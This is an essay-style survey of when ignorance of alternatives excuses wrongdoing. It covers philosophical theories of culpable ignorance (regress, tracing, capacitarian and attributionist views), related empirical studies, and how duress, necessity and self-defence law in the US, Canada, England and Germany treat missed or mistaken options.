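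A very loose limit would exclude only options that the person can't entertain at all, which is how Elliott (2018) defines unawareness in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*. It wouldn't help Ruth, who can easily entertain the thought of ringing the consultant. A stricter limit would count only beliefs that a person already holds, not those she would form if asked. Shasta had probably never considered whether she could throw a shoe out of the window, so she would have had to work out the answer. But Ruth already believes that she has the consultant's number, so this limit doesn't help her either. It may also exclude obvious options that the person has never had occasion to consider. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) argues that an account of how people discover new options should include even their dispositional attitudes to things they are still unaware of.

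King and Carruthers's account suggests a limit based on what the person cares about, though they discuss forgotten facts rather than options. Perhaps an unthought option counts if something activated the thought of it, but the thought did not get her attention because other things mattered more to her. One difficulty is that other people can rarely tell which thoughts were activated, as King and Carruthers acknowledge in discussing parents who forget a child in a hot car. Another is that this limit favours callous people, since a driver so indifferent to others that nothing ever makes him think of stopping would have a better excuse than one who feels a twinge of concern and ignores it.

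The most promising limit keeps Levy's idea of easy retrieval but drops the requirement that the information be online. One could ask what would have come to mind if the person had asked herself, "Is there anything else I could do?" This question doesn't suggest any particular option. Shasta would have answered at once that she could pull over, so she was aware of that option in the relevant sense. Ruth would probably not have thought of the card in her locker unless someone had mentioned the consultant. The time available matters too. Ruth has only seconds, whereas a factory owner who spends a month planning to dump waste in a river has time to remember almost anything he knows.

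Whether Shasta was at fault for not asking herself the question is a separate issue, on which theories of culpable ignorance disagree. The test also leaves some cases uncertain. If Ruth heard about the safer drug in March and didn't think of it in June, the verdict depends on whether the question would have reminded her of it, and she may not know that.

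## When is failing to notice an option itself blameworthy?

A ferry is taking on water, and the watertight door between the damaged hold and the engine room has jammed open. Nora, the officer on watch, presses the switch on the bridge to close it, but nothing happens. A manual release lever on the deck above would drop the door, but Nora never learned that it exists. As far as she knows, nothing can stop the flooding. The engine room fills and an engineer drowns.

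Under the awareness-of-alternatives condition, Nora is not directly to blame for leaving the door open, because she did not believe that she could close it. She may still be derivatively to blame. She joined the ship three weeks ago and missed the tour on which the chief officer shows newcomers the emergency equipment. Missing the tour is a benighting act in Holly Smith's sense, and Nora's blame seems to depend on why she missed it.

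### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman published an argument in 1997 that makes such blame very hard to establish, and Gideon Rosen published a version of it in 2004. Here is how the argument applies to Nora.

1. Nora is to blame for a wrong act that she does out of ignorance only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
2. Nobody can decide at will what to believe. So Nora is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from something that she did or failed to do earlier, such as missing the tour, and she is to blame for that.
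3. Missing the tour is like any other wrong act. Nora is directly to blame for it only if she knew what she was doing and had in mind, at the time, the belief that all things considered she ought to go.
4. If she lacked that belief, she missed the tour out of ignorance too, and steps 1 to 3 apply to that ignorance.
5. So if Nora is to blame for leaving the door open, her ignorance goes back to something that she did while clearly believing that she should not do it.

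Philosophers call acting against one's own judgment akrasia. If Nora lay in her bunk thinking that she ought to get up and go, she was akratic, and she is to blame for missing the tour and so for the open door. If she thought that such tours were a formality for beginners, whether she is to blame depends on where she got that idea. If an instructor whom she had every reason to trust told her so, she is blameless for the belief, for missing the tour and for the open door.

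Zimmerman and Rosen apply the same argument to moral ignorance. Suppose Nora knows about the lever but leaves the door open because the man in the engine room is a stowaway, and she grew up believing that stowaways' lives do not matter. On their view, she has an excuse unless she is to blame for having that belief. Rosen extends the argument to someone who knows she is doing wrong but thinks that self-interest sometimes outweighs morality, since she too is mistaken about what she has most reason to do.

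The conclusion is sceptical in two ways. Zimmerman and Levy think that ignorance seldom originates in akrasia, or knowingly acting against one's own judgment, so much ordinary blame is mistaken. Rosen thinks that nobody can tell whether it does in a particular case, so people should suspend judgment. He points out that other failings easily pass for akrasia. Nora may have talked herself into thinking that sleep mattered more that morning, in which case she acted on her judgment, however briefly she held it.

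In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick (2008) finds Rosen's doubt exaggerated. People often feel guilty or ashamed while doing something, which would be odd if they thought they were acting well. Sometimes they admit afterwards that they knew better. If Nora signed the attendance sheet as though she had been on the tour, that is some evidence that she knew she should have gone. The evidence is fallible, because a person may hide what she thinks is justified if she expects others to disagree, but people routinely accept fallible evidence about one another's minds. FitzPatrick thinks the more serious problem is the many cases in which nobody acted against her own judgment at any point, including much of the behaviour that people most want to condemn.

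The regress depends mostly on step 3's demand for a belief about wrongness. A belief about alternatives is much easier to find, since Nora surely knew that she *could* go on the tour, whatever she thought of it. Someone who requires awareness of alternatives but not a belief about wrongness can therefore end the regress at the tour. The regress continues only if going on the tour never occurred to her, perhaps because nobody mentioned it and she did not think to ask.

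Other philosophers require only a weaker belief about the act's moral significance. On Robichaud's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, it is enough that Nora saw sufficient reason to go, even if she did not think the reason decisive. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless think that awareness of running a risk can be enough, and apply this to people who risk forgetting something important. On either view, Nora may be to blame if she thought, "I should probably see where things are," and then went back to sleep. Neither view gives grounds for blaming an officer who sincerely believed that she had nothing to learn.

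### Could the earlier Nora have foreseen it?

Manuel Vargas objects to tracing responsibility back to an earlier fault because the agent may have had no idea where that fault would lead. Timpe explains in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that Vargas assumes a person is responsible for an outcome only if she could reasonably have foreseen it at some suitable earlier time. Vargas then describes people who seem responsible although no such time exists.

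At fifteen, Jeff decides that girls like jerks and sets about becoming one. He succeeds so well that being a jerk becomes his character. As a middle-aged manager he has to lay off some long-serving employees, and he does it rudely and without a thought for their feelings. He now behaves this way without reflection, and at fifteen he could not have foreseen that he would one day dismiss people cruelly.

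Nora's ignorance might have a similar history. Suppose the ferry offers no tour, and a new officer has to ask a colleague to show her round. Nora didn't ask, because she never asks anybody anything. When she was fifteen her classmates laughed at her questions, so she resolved to look as if she already knew the answers, and this became a habit. She made that decision freely, but nobody her age could have foreseen a jammed door on a ferry.

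John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that she did not need to. Jeff could not have foreseen that he would dismiss those employees on that day in that manner, but he could easily have foreseen that if he became a jerk, he would at some point treat some people badly, and they think that is enough. In the same way, the young Nora could have foreseen that someone who never asks questions will sometimes not know something other people need her to know.

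This answers Vargas on foresight, but it doesn't show that Nora is blameworthy. Almost any habit, even generosity, will foreseeably lead a person to let somebody down one day. Jeff set out to be unpleasant, and his later rudeness is exactly what made that plan wrong, whereas Nora only wanted her classmates to stop laughing. Tracing can make someone blameworthy for later conduct only if the earlier decision deserved some blame, and Nora's decision at fifteen hardly deserved any.

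Fischer and Tognazzini's discussion of another of Vargas's cases suggests a better time to examine. Paulina freezes in terror when an alligator approaches her two-year-old son in a park near Tallahassee, and the boy dies. She had known since childhood that she was afraid of such animals, and could have had therapy before she planned to have children. Vargas rightly says that she could not have foreseen then what her fear would lead to. Fischer and Tognazzini look instead at the days before the trip, when she could have read about the wildlife in Florida. For Nora, the corresponding time is her three weeks on board.

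Timpe adds that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before someone ought to consider it. He compares two equally skilled jugglers in a busy station. Alvin juggles watches borrowed from passers-by, and Bertha juggles glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but Bertha should think much harder about that possibility. Similarly, a flood in any given month is improbable but can kill everyone on a ferry, so a new officer ought to give it some thought even if she gives none to the coffee machine.

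Nora, however, gave it no thought, and Timpe has to say whether that ignorance was culpable. His own condition allows blame to trace back to a time when the agent either believed that her conduct might lead to the later act or was *culpably* ignorant that it might. He acknowledges that this risks circularity, because tracing cannot explain which ignorance is culpable if it already relies on that notion. He suggests, without defending the idea at length, that a person might count as culpably ignorant only if most people in similar circumstances would have known. Nora's blame would then depend on what other officers know. On a ship where hardly anybody learns the emergency equipment, she and everyone else would have an excuse.

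Timpe would also hold Nora responsible if she would have acted the same way knowing what might happen. Hartman rejects this view of concomitant ignorance, and the condition probably doesn't apply to Nora anyway, since she would have asked about the door at once if she had foreseen the engineer's death.

### Should she have known, and could she?

Capacitarians avoid the regress by denying that blame for an unwitting act has to come from an earlier, knowing one. They think a person can be directly to blame for something she was unaware of if she should have been aware of it and could have been. In George Sher's best-known example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A long row over some misbehaviour and an unfair punishment delays her, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. Many people blame her even though she loves the dog, bore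 it no ill will, and committed no earlier fault, since leaving it for a few minutes was harmless enough.

Unlike Alessandra, who knew about the dog and could have remembered it, Nora has nothing to remember. Whether capacitarians blame her for what she did during the flood depends on what she could have noticed. Suppose a red sign pointing to the release hangs two metres from her, and she looks past it because she is counting the crew. The three leading capacitarians give somewhat different accounts of her case.

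- Sher thinks that she is to blame if she should and could have noticed the sign and if her failure came from features that make her the person she is. These need not be faults. Her concern for the crew would do.
- Randolph Clarke thinks that her ignorance can fall below a reasonable standard without being culpable itself, and that she can be to blame for what she does because of it.
- Fernando Rudy-Hiller thinks that she is to blame for the ignorance too, provided that she was able to notice the sign and nothing significant got in the way. Alarms and rising water may well count as significant.

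If there is no sign, nothing in the situation would have told Nora about the lever, and capacitarians should excuse her for not using it. They can still blame her for going the previous three weeks without asking how the doors work, because a new officer ought to think of asking, and she had the ability and plenty of time. They can blame her even though the question never crossed her mind, so they don't need to trace her ignorance back to an earlier moment when she knowingly did wrong.

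The most obvious difficulty is that people do not notice or remember things by deciding to, and Levy again objects that it is unreasonable to expect of people something that depends on luck. Capacitarians disagree about how to respond. Sher gives up the requirement of control. Clarke says the standard for awareness is a way of assessing people's ignorance and does not impose a duty on them. Rudy-Hiller argues that people do have enough control over what they notice, and Samuel Murray has offered evidence for a capacity of vigilance that provides this control.

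It is also hard to say what Nora "could" have noticed. Sher's test is whether she would have noticed the sign in a suitable range of similar situations. If she would have seen it in ninety floods out of a hundred, she presumably had the capacity, but it sounds wrong to say she had it if she would have seen it in only five. Yet if a single success is enough, almost nobody has an excuse. Clarke and Rudy-Hiller look at past performance instead, but a poor record may show only that she did not care, and a good record may be out of date. Nora has never been in a flood, so her only record is from drills.

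Finally, it is unclear why an innocent slip deserves blame. Sher counts even the speed of a person's inferences among the features that make her who she is. Angela Smith objects that someone is not blameworthy merely because her psychology caused a bad result, and that the failure must reflect what she judges to be important. This objection is strong when Nora overlooks a sign because she is counting heads, but much weaker when she spends three weeks on a ship without wondering how its doors close. She must have had dozens of occasions to think of it in that time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

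### Vice and lack of concern

FitzPatrick agrees with Rosen that people who act from ignorance are to blame only if the ignorance is their fault, but he thinks it can be their fault without akrasia. His example is Mr. Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his business methods are acceptable. For years Potter has dismissed the arguments of people around him who could have taught him better. Nothing in his abilities or surroundings prevented him from learning. His ignorance came from the voluntary exercise of vices such as arrogance and laziness, and it was reasonable to expect him not to indulge them.

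FitzPatrick still requires Potter to know in general that beliefs need checking. Potter does know this, since he would never rely on one biased source for stock market advice, but he fails to apply the same standard to his moral views. Nora may be like him. If she makes every cadet learn the equipment on their first day but assumes that an officer with her experience doesn't need to, she knows the standard and arrogantly exempts herself. FitzPatrick would then hold her directly to blame for not learning the equipment and derivatively to blame for the open door.

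His account also gives plausible answers about honest lapses. In an example he takes from Rosen, a doctor orders the wrong blood for a patient because it does not occur to her to check the chart. If nothing like this has happened to her before, she may be blameless. But if she often forgets such things and has been too embarrassed to ask colleagues to check her orders, she is to blame for not asking them. Similarly, Nora has a better excuse if she missed one tour while looking after a sick passenger than if she has missed the tour on every ship she has joined.

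Levy applies his usual test of what people can do rationally and concludes that Potter could not reason his way out of his arrogance, because he does not regard it as a vice. FitzPatrick can reply that Potter could start from what he already accepts about checking beliefs in business. The wording of FitzPatrick's condition has a different weakness. He writes that ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid it but failed to do so through akrasia or through the "culpable, nonakratic exercise" of a vice, which uses culpability to explain culpability. He could remove the circularity by letting reasonable expectations decide when exercising a vice is culpable, but those expectations would then explain nearly all of the culpability, and it would be unclear why a vice must be involved.

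Matthew Talbert drops the appeal to reasonable expectations. He is an attributionist, one of the quality-of-will theorists who look only at the attitudes a person's conduct expresses. He would therefore blame the Nora who leaves a stowaway to drown, even if her upbringing left her unable to see anything wrong with it. She knows what she is doing, and her act expresses the judgment that the man does not matter.

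Talbert's view is more lenient toward the Nora who does not know about the lever. She expresses no contempt for the engineer by leaving the door open, because she thinks she cannot close it. Skipping the tour might express something objectionable if she thought the crew's safety was not worth an hour of her time, but if she simply never thought of it, Talbert finds nothing to blame. Angela Smith, whose view is otherwise similar, thinks a failure to notice can itself reveal a lack of concern, as when someone forgets a friend's birthday. She could blame Nora for never wondering about the doors if Nora failed to wonder because she did not much care what happened to the people behind them.

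Critics such as FitzPatrick and Levy object that Talbert leaves out desert. People usually think that a wrongdoer deserves harsh treatment partly because she could reasonably have been expected to act better, but the stowaway's killer, as described, could not reasonably have been expected to. Attributionists also have little to say about someone who means well but is careless, although a careless officer can do as much harm as a cruel one.

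### Which options come to mind, and whom people blame

Theories that ask what Nora could have thought of depend partly on psychology, and there is some evidence about which options people find easy to think of. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, studied how people judge possibility when they have no time to reflect. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), participants recruited online read about people trying to solve a problem and judged whether various events were possible. Some events were immoral, such as a mugging, and others were physically impossible, such as turning a hat into a candy bar. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had to wait 1.5 seconds before answering. Those who hurried called as many as half of the immoral acts impossible, compared with about a quarter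 for those who waited.

The researchers' summary on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2017) reports a smaller effect of the same kind for irrational acts, and similar results for judgments about what somebody "could" or "might" do. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the basic finding in *The moral landscape of war*. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) review research across the cognitive sciences and conclude that, by default, people consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. Phillips and Cushman explain this as a sensible shortcut, because the number of possible actions is endless and immoral ones are rarely good solutions.

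If that is right, the options that come to mind most easily are usually permissible ones. Difficulty in thinking of a decent alternative will therefore seldom be the reason a wrongdoer fails the awareness-of-alternatives condition. The shortcut can mislead people in emergencies, though, when the right act is one that would normally be wrong. Suppose the lever is in the captain's locked cabin, and Nora knows it is there. With seconds to act, she may not think of breaking down the door. That would be some excuse, and a capacitarian could treat her haste as an impediment to thinking of that option.

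The experiment is only indirect evidence about cases like Nora's, because the participants judged acts that the experimenters had described to them, whereas nobody mentions the lever to Nora. The results may tell us more about people who judge her. According to Imperfect Cognitions, judgments about whether someone was *forced* to do something follow the quick, default sense of what is possible rather than the considered one. So when observers say that an officer "had no choice", they may partly mean that her other options were wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about using such reactions to test the awareness condition, which concerns what the officer believed.

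Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, tested whether people excuse those who do not know the facts. The final sample was 1,070 people recruited online. Each read about a passenger who stays seated on a full train when a person with a broken leg gets on. The passenger was either awake or asleep, and was either "you" or someone called Alex. Each participant then rated one of three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the passenger ought to give up the seat, was worthy of blame for not doing so, or was worthy of forgiveness.

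Most participants agreed that even a sleeping passenger ought to give up the seat. The most common answer was 7 when the passenger was awake and 6 when asleep. Blame depended much more on awareness. Participants most often agreed with blaming the awake passenger and disagreed with blaming the sleeping one, a highly significant difference (p = 2.35 × 10⁻¹³). They were also more willing to forgive the sleeping passenger (p = 3.34 × 10⁻⁹). Whether the passenger was Alex or "you" made no significant difference to blame or forgiveness. A pilot study with 64 responses gave similar results.

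So ordinary people seem able to judge that someone failed to do what she ought to have done without blaming her, which is what defenders of the awareness condition say about Nora during the flood. But a sleeping passenger is unaware of everything, including that someone needs the seat, and she cannot stand up until she wakes. In reply, the paper cites studies in which people assign obligations even to those who cannot fulfil them, but this does not show that inability has no effect on *blame*. A closer test of the awareness condition would use a passenger who is awake and sees the crutches but does not know that the carriage has a folding seat, which she would need both hands to open.

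The study also does not address the question that divides theories of culpable ignorance, because the participants never learn why the passenger fell asleep. Research on forgetting comes closer to addressing it. Levy and Talbert suspect that people blame Alessandra because they see the harm to the dog and wrongly infer that she did not care enough. But in a 2019 study by Murray and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people assigned responsibility for forgetting mainly according to whether the person had had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less according to how much she seemed to care. This favours the capacitarian view as an account of ordinary opinion. By the same standard, people should judge Nora more harshly for her three weeks on board than for her few minutes on the bridge.

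## How does criminal law treat missed and mistaken alternatives?

In most criminal trials, nobody asks what the defendant thought her options were. The prosecution has to prove what she did and, for most serious crimes, what she knew or intended, for example that she knew her act would kill. It doesn't have to prove that she believed she could do something else. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court held that prisoners are guilty of escape if they knew they were leaving without permission. A defendant's beliefs about her alternatives usually matter only if she raises a defence.

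### Duress and necessity

Duress and necessity are defences for people who broke the law to avoid serious harm. Duress covers a person who acted because somebody threatened her with death or serious injury. Necessity traditionally covers danger from natural forces that makes breaking the law the lesser evil. In the U.S. Supreme Court's example, a man who destroys a dike because somebody will otherwise kill him can plead duress, and one who destroys it to save more valuable property from flooding can plead necessity. Modern courts often blur the distinction, and according to *Duress by threats in German law*, the source of the danger makes no difference in Germany.

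Both defences fail if the defendant had a reasonable, lawful way to avoid the harm. The first man has no defence if he could safely have slipped away and rung the police, and the second has none if opening a sluice would have been enough. The usual requirement that the danger be immediate serves much the same purpose, since somebody who expects to be attacked next month normally has time to get help. But some people have nobody to turn to, however much time they have. In a passage reproduced in a Garden Court Chambers handout for lawyers, English judges said that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam, English law would not have denied her a defence.

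Lawyers also distinguish justifications from excuses. A justified act is right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances, while an excused act is wrong but it would be unfair to punish the person for it.

### Whose view of the options counts?

On another crossing, Nora's ferry has 200 people aboard when the sea breaks into the engine room, where an engineer lies unconscious. A passenger called Simon shuts the watertight door, knowing the engineer will drown, because he believes the ship will otherwise sink with everyone on it, himself included. In fact, a pump would have kept the ship afloat with the door open. Its switch was on the wall beside him, under a large sign, but he was frightened and didn't look.

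The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Its necessity defence, section 3.02, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Justification*, covers conduct that the actor "believes to be necessary" to avoid a harm. That harm must also be greater than the harm that the law he breaks is meant to prevent. Simon honestly believed that he had to release the door, and 200 deaths are worse than one, so he initially has a defence to every charge.

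A defendant who was reckless or negligent in judging that the act was necessary loses the defence for any crime that requires only recklessness or negligence. Pennsylvania's version of this rule, in Justia's *2017 Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes* (2017), is almost identical. Simon was careless, so he is guilty of negligent homicide but not of murder. If he had suspected there was a pump and hadn't bothered to look, he would have been reckless, and guilty of manslaughter. If the pump had been hidden, he would not be guilty of any crime.

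Few American defendants can rely on this section as its drafters wrote it. Hoffheimer reports in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any necessity defence, and that the other states have heavily restricted theirs. Hawaii adopted the rule about careless judgments. But according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302*, legislators also introduced a "reasonable man standard", which seems to make that rule largely redundant, because a careless belief would give no defence anyway.

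Canadian judges have been stricter. In *Perka v. The Queen* (1984), a ship carrying cannabis from Colombia towards Alaska had engine trouble in bad weather, and the crew brought it in to the coast of Vancouver Island. They said they did so only to save their lives, and a jury acquitted them of importing drugs. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that necessity could excuse people in such a position, because nobody really chooses to break the law when the only alternative is to die. But it upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury to consider whether the crew had a reasonable legal alternative.

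In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), the same court considered the case of Robert Latimer, who had killed his twelve-year-old daughter Tracy by piping exhaust fumes into the cab of his truck. Tracy had severe cerebral palsy and was in great pain. The court held that a defendant pleading necessity must honestly believe, on reasonable grounds, that he faces imminent peril and has no reasonable legal alternative. Jurors may consider his situation and characteristics when they decide what was reasonable, a test that Canadian lawyers call modified objective. Latimer failed this test because he could have agreed to a feeding tube, which would have allowed better pain relief, placed Tracy in a group home, or continued to care for her.

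Simon's belief was honest, but a reasonable passenger would probably have glanced at the wall. If so, he has no defence in Canada and is guilty of the same crime as a man who saw the switch and ignored it. But if panic would have kept most sensible people from noticing the switch too, he meets this part of the test. The court in *Latimer* left open whether necessity can ever excuse a killing.

Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) has separate sections for justification and excuse. Under section 34, an act that averts a danger is lawful if the interest it protects "substantially outweighs" the one it damages. German lawyers generally refuse to weigh lives against each other, so section 34 doesn't help Simon. Under section 35, a person acts without guilt if he breaks the law to save himself, a relative or someone close to him from a danger to life, limb or liberty that "cannot otherwise be averted".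 The pump could have averted the danger, so Simon has to rely on section 35(2), which covers people who wrongly believe that the conditions for the excuse exist. If they could have avoided the mistake, the court must convict them but reduce the penalty; otherwise they aren't punished.

Intentional killing normally carries five to fifteen years in prison in Germany, and the reduction lowers the minimum to two years and the maximum to eleven years and three months. Under the code, people whose legal position obliges them to accept the danger also cannot use the excuse. Nora, as a ship's officer, might therefore lose both the excuse and the reduction for doing exactly what Simon did.

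| | Simon could not reasonably have known about the pump | Simon carelessly missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Guilty of nothing | Guilty of negligent homicide |
| Canadian necessity | Excused, if necessity can excuse killing | No defence to murder |
| German section 35(2) | Acts without guilt | Guilty of intentional killing, with a reduced penalty |

Most people would blame Simon more than someone who had no chance of finding the pump, but much less than someone who saw the switch and let the engineer drown anyway. The American and German rules both allow for this. The Canadian rule doesn't, and judges can do little to correct it in sentencing, because murder carries a mandatory life sentence there.

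### Escape and police protection

The four prisoners in *Bailey* escaped from the District of Columbia jail in August 1976 and stayed free for between one and three and a half months. They said that guards had let fires fill their cellblock with smoke, had beaten some of them and had threatened to kill them. One of them, Ralph Walker, also said that he had not received proper treatment for his epilepsy. The trial judge refused to let the juries consider duress because none of the men had turned himself in.

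The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him by six votes to two. Escape is a continuing crime, so a prisoner needs an excuse for staying away as well as for leaving. To be excused, he must offer evidence of a genuine effort to surrender as soon as the danger has passed. A man who runs from a burning jail may have a good defence for leaving, since "he is not to be hanged because he would not stay to be burnt", but the fire doesn't excuse him for staying away once he is safe. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, agreed that the men had to justify their absence but thought an attempt to surrender should not be the only way to do so.

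The prisoners might well have said that they could not surrender. Three of them said they had heard, through people close to them, that the FBI would kill them. Walker claimed that he had called the FBI three times, and that an agent had promised not to harm him but could not promise to keep him out of the same jail. An FBI agent said that he would normally have heard of any such call and had not. A jury could have decided whom to believe, but the majority held that none of the four had offered enough evidence for a jury to consider the defence. They needed evidence that they had tried to give themselves up, and believing that surrender would be useless or fatal was not enough.

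In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), the English Court of Appeal was more willing to consider the options from the defendant's position. Linda Hudson, 17, and Elaine Taylor, 19, were the main witnesses to a fight in a Salford pub. A group of men, including Farrell, who had a reputation for violence, warned Hudson that they would cut her up if she gave evidence against the attacker. In court, the two young women saw Farrell in the public gallery and pretended not to recognise the attacker, who was acquitted. At their own trial for perjury, the judge told the jury that this could not be duress, because the police and the court were there to protect them when they lied.

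The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, reasoning that a threat Farrell could carry out in the streets of Salford that night might be just as compelling as one he could carry out in court. The prosecution argued that anyone who passes up a chance to go to the police should lose the defence. The judges rejected this rule because it took no account of whether the police could have given effective protection. The prosecution can still defeat the defence by proving that a defendant failed to take an opportunity "reasonably open to him", but jurors must consider his age and circumstances and any risks involved.

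The House of Lords was less generous in *R v Hasan* (2005). Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He said that her boyfriend, Frank Sullivan, had boasted to him of several murders. By his account, Sullivan and another man ambushed him outside his home and told him to steal the contents of a safe or see his family harmed. The second man drove him to the house, gave him a knife and said he was carrying a gun. Hasan broke in but could not open or move the safe. The trial judge told the jury, among other things, to convict if they were sure that Hasan could have avoided acting as he did without harm coming to his family. They convicted him, and he was sentenced to nine years in prison.

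According to a case summary by E-Law Resources, a website for law students, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because nothing suggested that Hasan could have taken evasive action and there had been an error about whether he should have foreseen the kind of crime he might have to commit. The Lords restored it. In the leading speech, Lord Bingham held that a defendant's belief in the threat must be reasonable as well as genuine. He also doubted *Hudson and Taylor*, because he could not accept that a witness in a courtroom, where nobody could carry out the threat, had no chance to avoid giving in to it. The site's general guide, *The Defence of Duress in Criminal Law*, treats *Hasan* as a sign that courts should be stricter when a defendant could have gone to the police.

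Taken literally, the question about Hasan's opportunities does not concern his beliefs. If someone had left a gate unlocked behind him, he could have escaped, even if he had no way of knowing about the gate. He would then be convicted for missing an option that even a very alert person would have missed, as Ruth missed the safer drug. The phrase "reasonably open" in *Hudson and Taylor* avoids this result, since it would be odd to call an option reasonably open to someone who could not have discovered it.

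### Options narrowed by abuse

The most difficult cases involve people whose partners have taught them that there is no way out. The leading Canadian judgment, *R. v. Lavallee* (1990), concerns self-defence. Self-defence differs from duress and necessity because the person harmed is the supposed attacker rather than an innocent third party. But the case raises the same question about alternatives, because Canadian law then required a defendant who killed in self-defence to have believed, on reasonable grounds, that she could not otherwise save herself.

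Angelique Lavallee was 22 and lived with Kevin Rust, who had often beaten her. She told the police that during a party at their house in 1986, he threatened to get her after the guests had gone if she didn't kill him first. She shot him in the back of the head as he left the room. A psychiatrist, Fred Shane, testified that years of violence had left her feeling unable to leave, and that she had sincerely believed she would die that night unless she killed him. The jury acquitted her, an appeal court ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court of Canada restored the acquittal.

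Justice Bertha Wilson held that the expert evidence was admissible because jurors might otherwise think that a woman who was really being beaten would have left. The evidence could help them understand why Lavallee feared for her life when Rust was walking away and why she thought she had no alternative. The jury had to decide whether her belief was reasonable in light of her history, and they could not dismiss it just because they would have walked out themselves.

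The evidence could support Lavallee in two ways. If she could have left safely but violence had made her unable to see it, she made a mistake that was reasonable for someone with her experience. If she was right that Rust would find her wherever she went, she had no safe alternative and made no mistake. An expert who talks about helplessness suggests the first, though many abused women face the second. In *R. v. Malott* (1998), Justice L'Heureux-Dubé, joined by Justice McLachlin, warned that if courts turned such evidence into a stereotype, a woman who had shown herself capable in other parts of her life might seem not to deserve the defence.

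Canadian judges have since applied a similar test to duress. In *R. v. Ryan* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada asked whether a reasonable person with the defendant's characteristics and experience would have concluded that there was no safe avenue of escape. Nicole Ryan had tried to hire an undercover police officer to kill her husband, who, according to her evidence, had terrorised her. The court held that she could not plead duress, because her husband had not threatened her in order to make her commit a crime. It nevertheless prevented a new trial, partly because of what she had been through.

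Jennifer Johnson, an English defendant with a comparable history, did less well in the Court of Appeal in *R v Johnson* (2022). Her partner, Russell Bishop, stood trial in 1987 for murdering two nine-year-old girls. She had told the police that a sweatshirt linked to the killer was his, but she denied it in court, and the jury acquitted him. In 1990 he abducted and tried to kill another girl, and in 2018 a second jury convicted him of the murders. Johnson admitted that she had lied but said that Bishop had beaten and raped her, threatened to kill her, and left her with no will of her own.

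Her trial judge asked the jury whether they were sure that she had an opportunity to escape the threats, and that a reasonable person in her situation, with those of her characteristics that they accepted, would have taken it. He mentioned the police, the court officials and the judge at Bishop's trial. The jury convicted her, and she received six years. Her lawyers argued that the defence of duress takes too little account of people whose capacity to act has been broken by violence. The Court of Appeal called this argument "extreme in its terms" and noted that her lawyers had said little to support it.

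The German rule on avoidable mistakes mattered in a 2003 case before the Federal Court of Justice. A woman had shot her violent husband while he slept. The court doubted that killing him was the only way to end the danger, since she could have sought help from the police or a women's refuge. But it sent the case back for the trial judges to consider whether she had mistakenly believed there was no other way out, and whether she could have avoided that mistake. The rule lets a court find that a defendant had alternatives and still punish her less because she didn't see them. A Canadian or English jury that finds her belief unreasonable has to reject the defence completely.

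### Justified without knowing it

Defendants can also make the opposite mistake and think that a lawful alternative exists when it doesn't. The classic English case on unknown justification is *R v Dadson* (1850). Dadson, a constable guarding a wood from thieves, shot a man in the leg as he ran away with stolen timber. The law then allowed a constable to shoot a fleeing felon whom he could not otherwise catch, but stealing wood was a felony only for someone with two previous convictions. The man had two, but Dadson didn't know that, and the judges upheld his conviction for shooting with intent to cause serious harm.

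Suppose Simon hates the engineer and closes the door to kill him, believing that the pump works. The pump is in fact broken, and closing the door is the only way to save the ship. But the broken pump plays no part in Simon's decision, just as Black's presence plays no part in the agent's decision in Frankfurt's case. Under the Model Penal Code, Simon has no defence because he does not believe the killing is necessary. Section 34 of the German code covers people who act to avert a danger, and Simon does not. Duress has a similar requirement. The jury in Johnson's case had to consider whether she lied *because* she believed the threats.

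Lawyers disagree about whether such a person should be guilty of the full crime. Paul Robinson argues that he has done nothing the law forbids, since anybody who knew the facts would have been entitled to close the door. For Robinson, Simon is guilty only of an attempt, because he tried to kill unlawfully and failed. George Fletcher replies that a justification is an exception to a rule, and that only a person who acts for the reason behind the exception should benefit from it. Many German scholars would convict him of an attempt, for which Germany's *Criminal Code* allows a lighter sentence.

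The attempt solution better fits the case of the man on the pier, who seems to be to blame for deciding not to help the drowning child but not for her death. Unlike him, Simon did cause a death, the engineer's, but a well-informed and decent person would have caused it too. Convicting Simon of attempted murder punishes the choice he thought he was making without treating the outcome as a wrong.

### How the legal tests compare with the philosophical ones

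If the awareness-of-alternatives condition is applied strictly, a person who sincerely sees no permissible alternative is not directly blameworthy, however trivial the thing she wants to avoid. None of these legal systems goes that far. A man who burns down a rival's barn because he thinks honour leaves him no choice has no defence in any of them, since the courts consider what he was trying to avoid as well as what options he saw.

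The Model Penal Code's treatment of Simon is fairly close to the condition. It separates the killing, which he thought was necessary, from his failure to look at the wall, and he is guilty only of a crime that matches the failure. This resembles tracing, but Zimmerman and Rosen would excuse Simon altogether unless he knew that he ought to look, whereas negligence is enough for guilt under the code.

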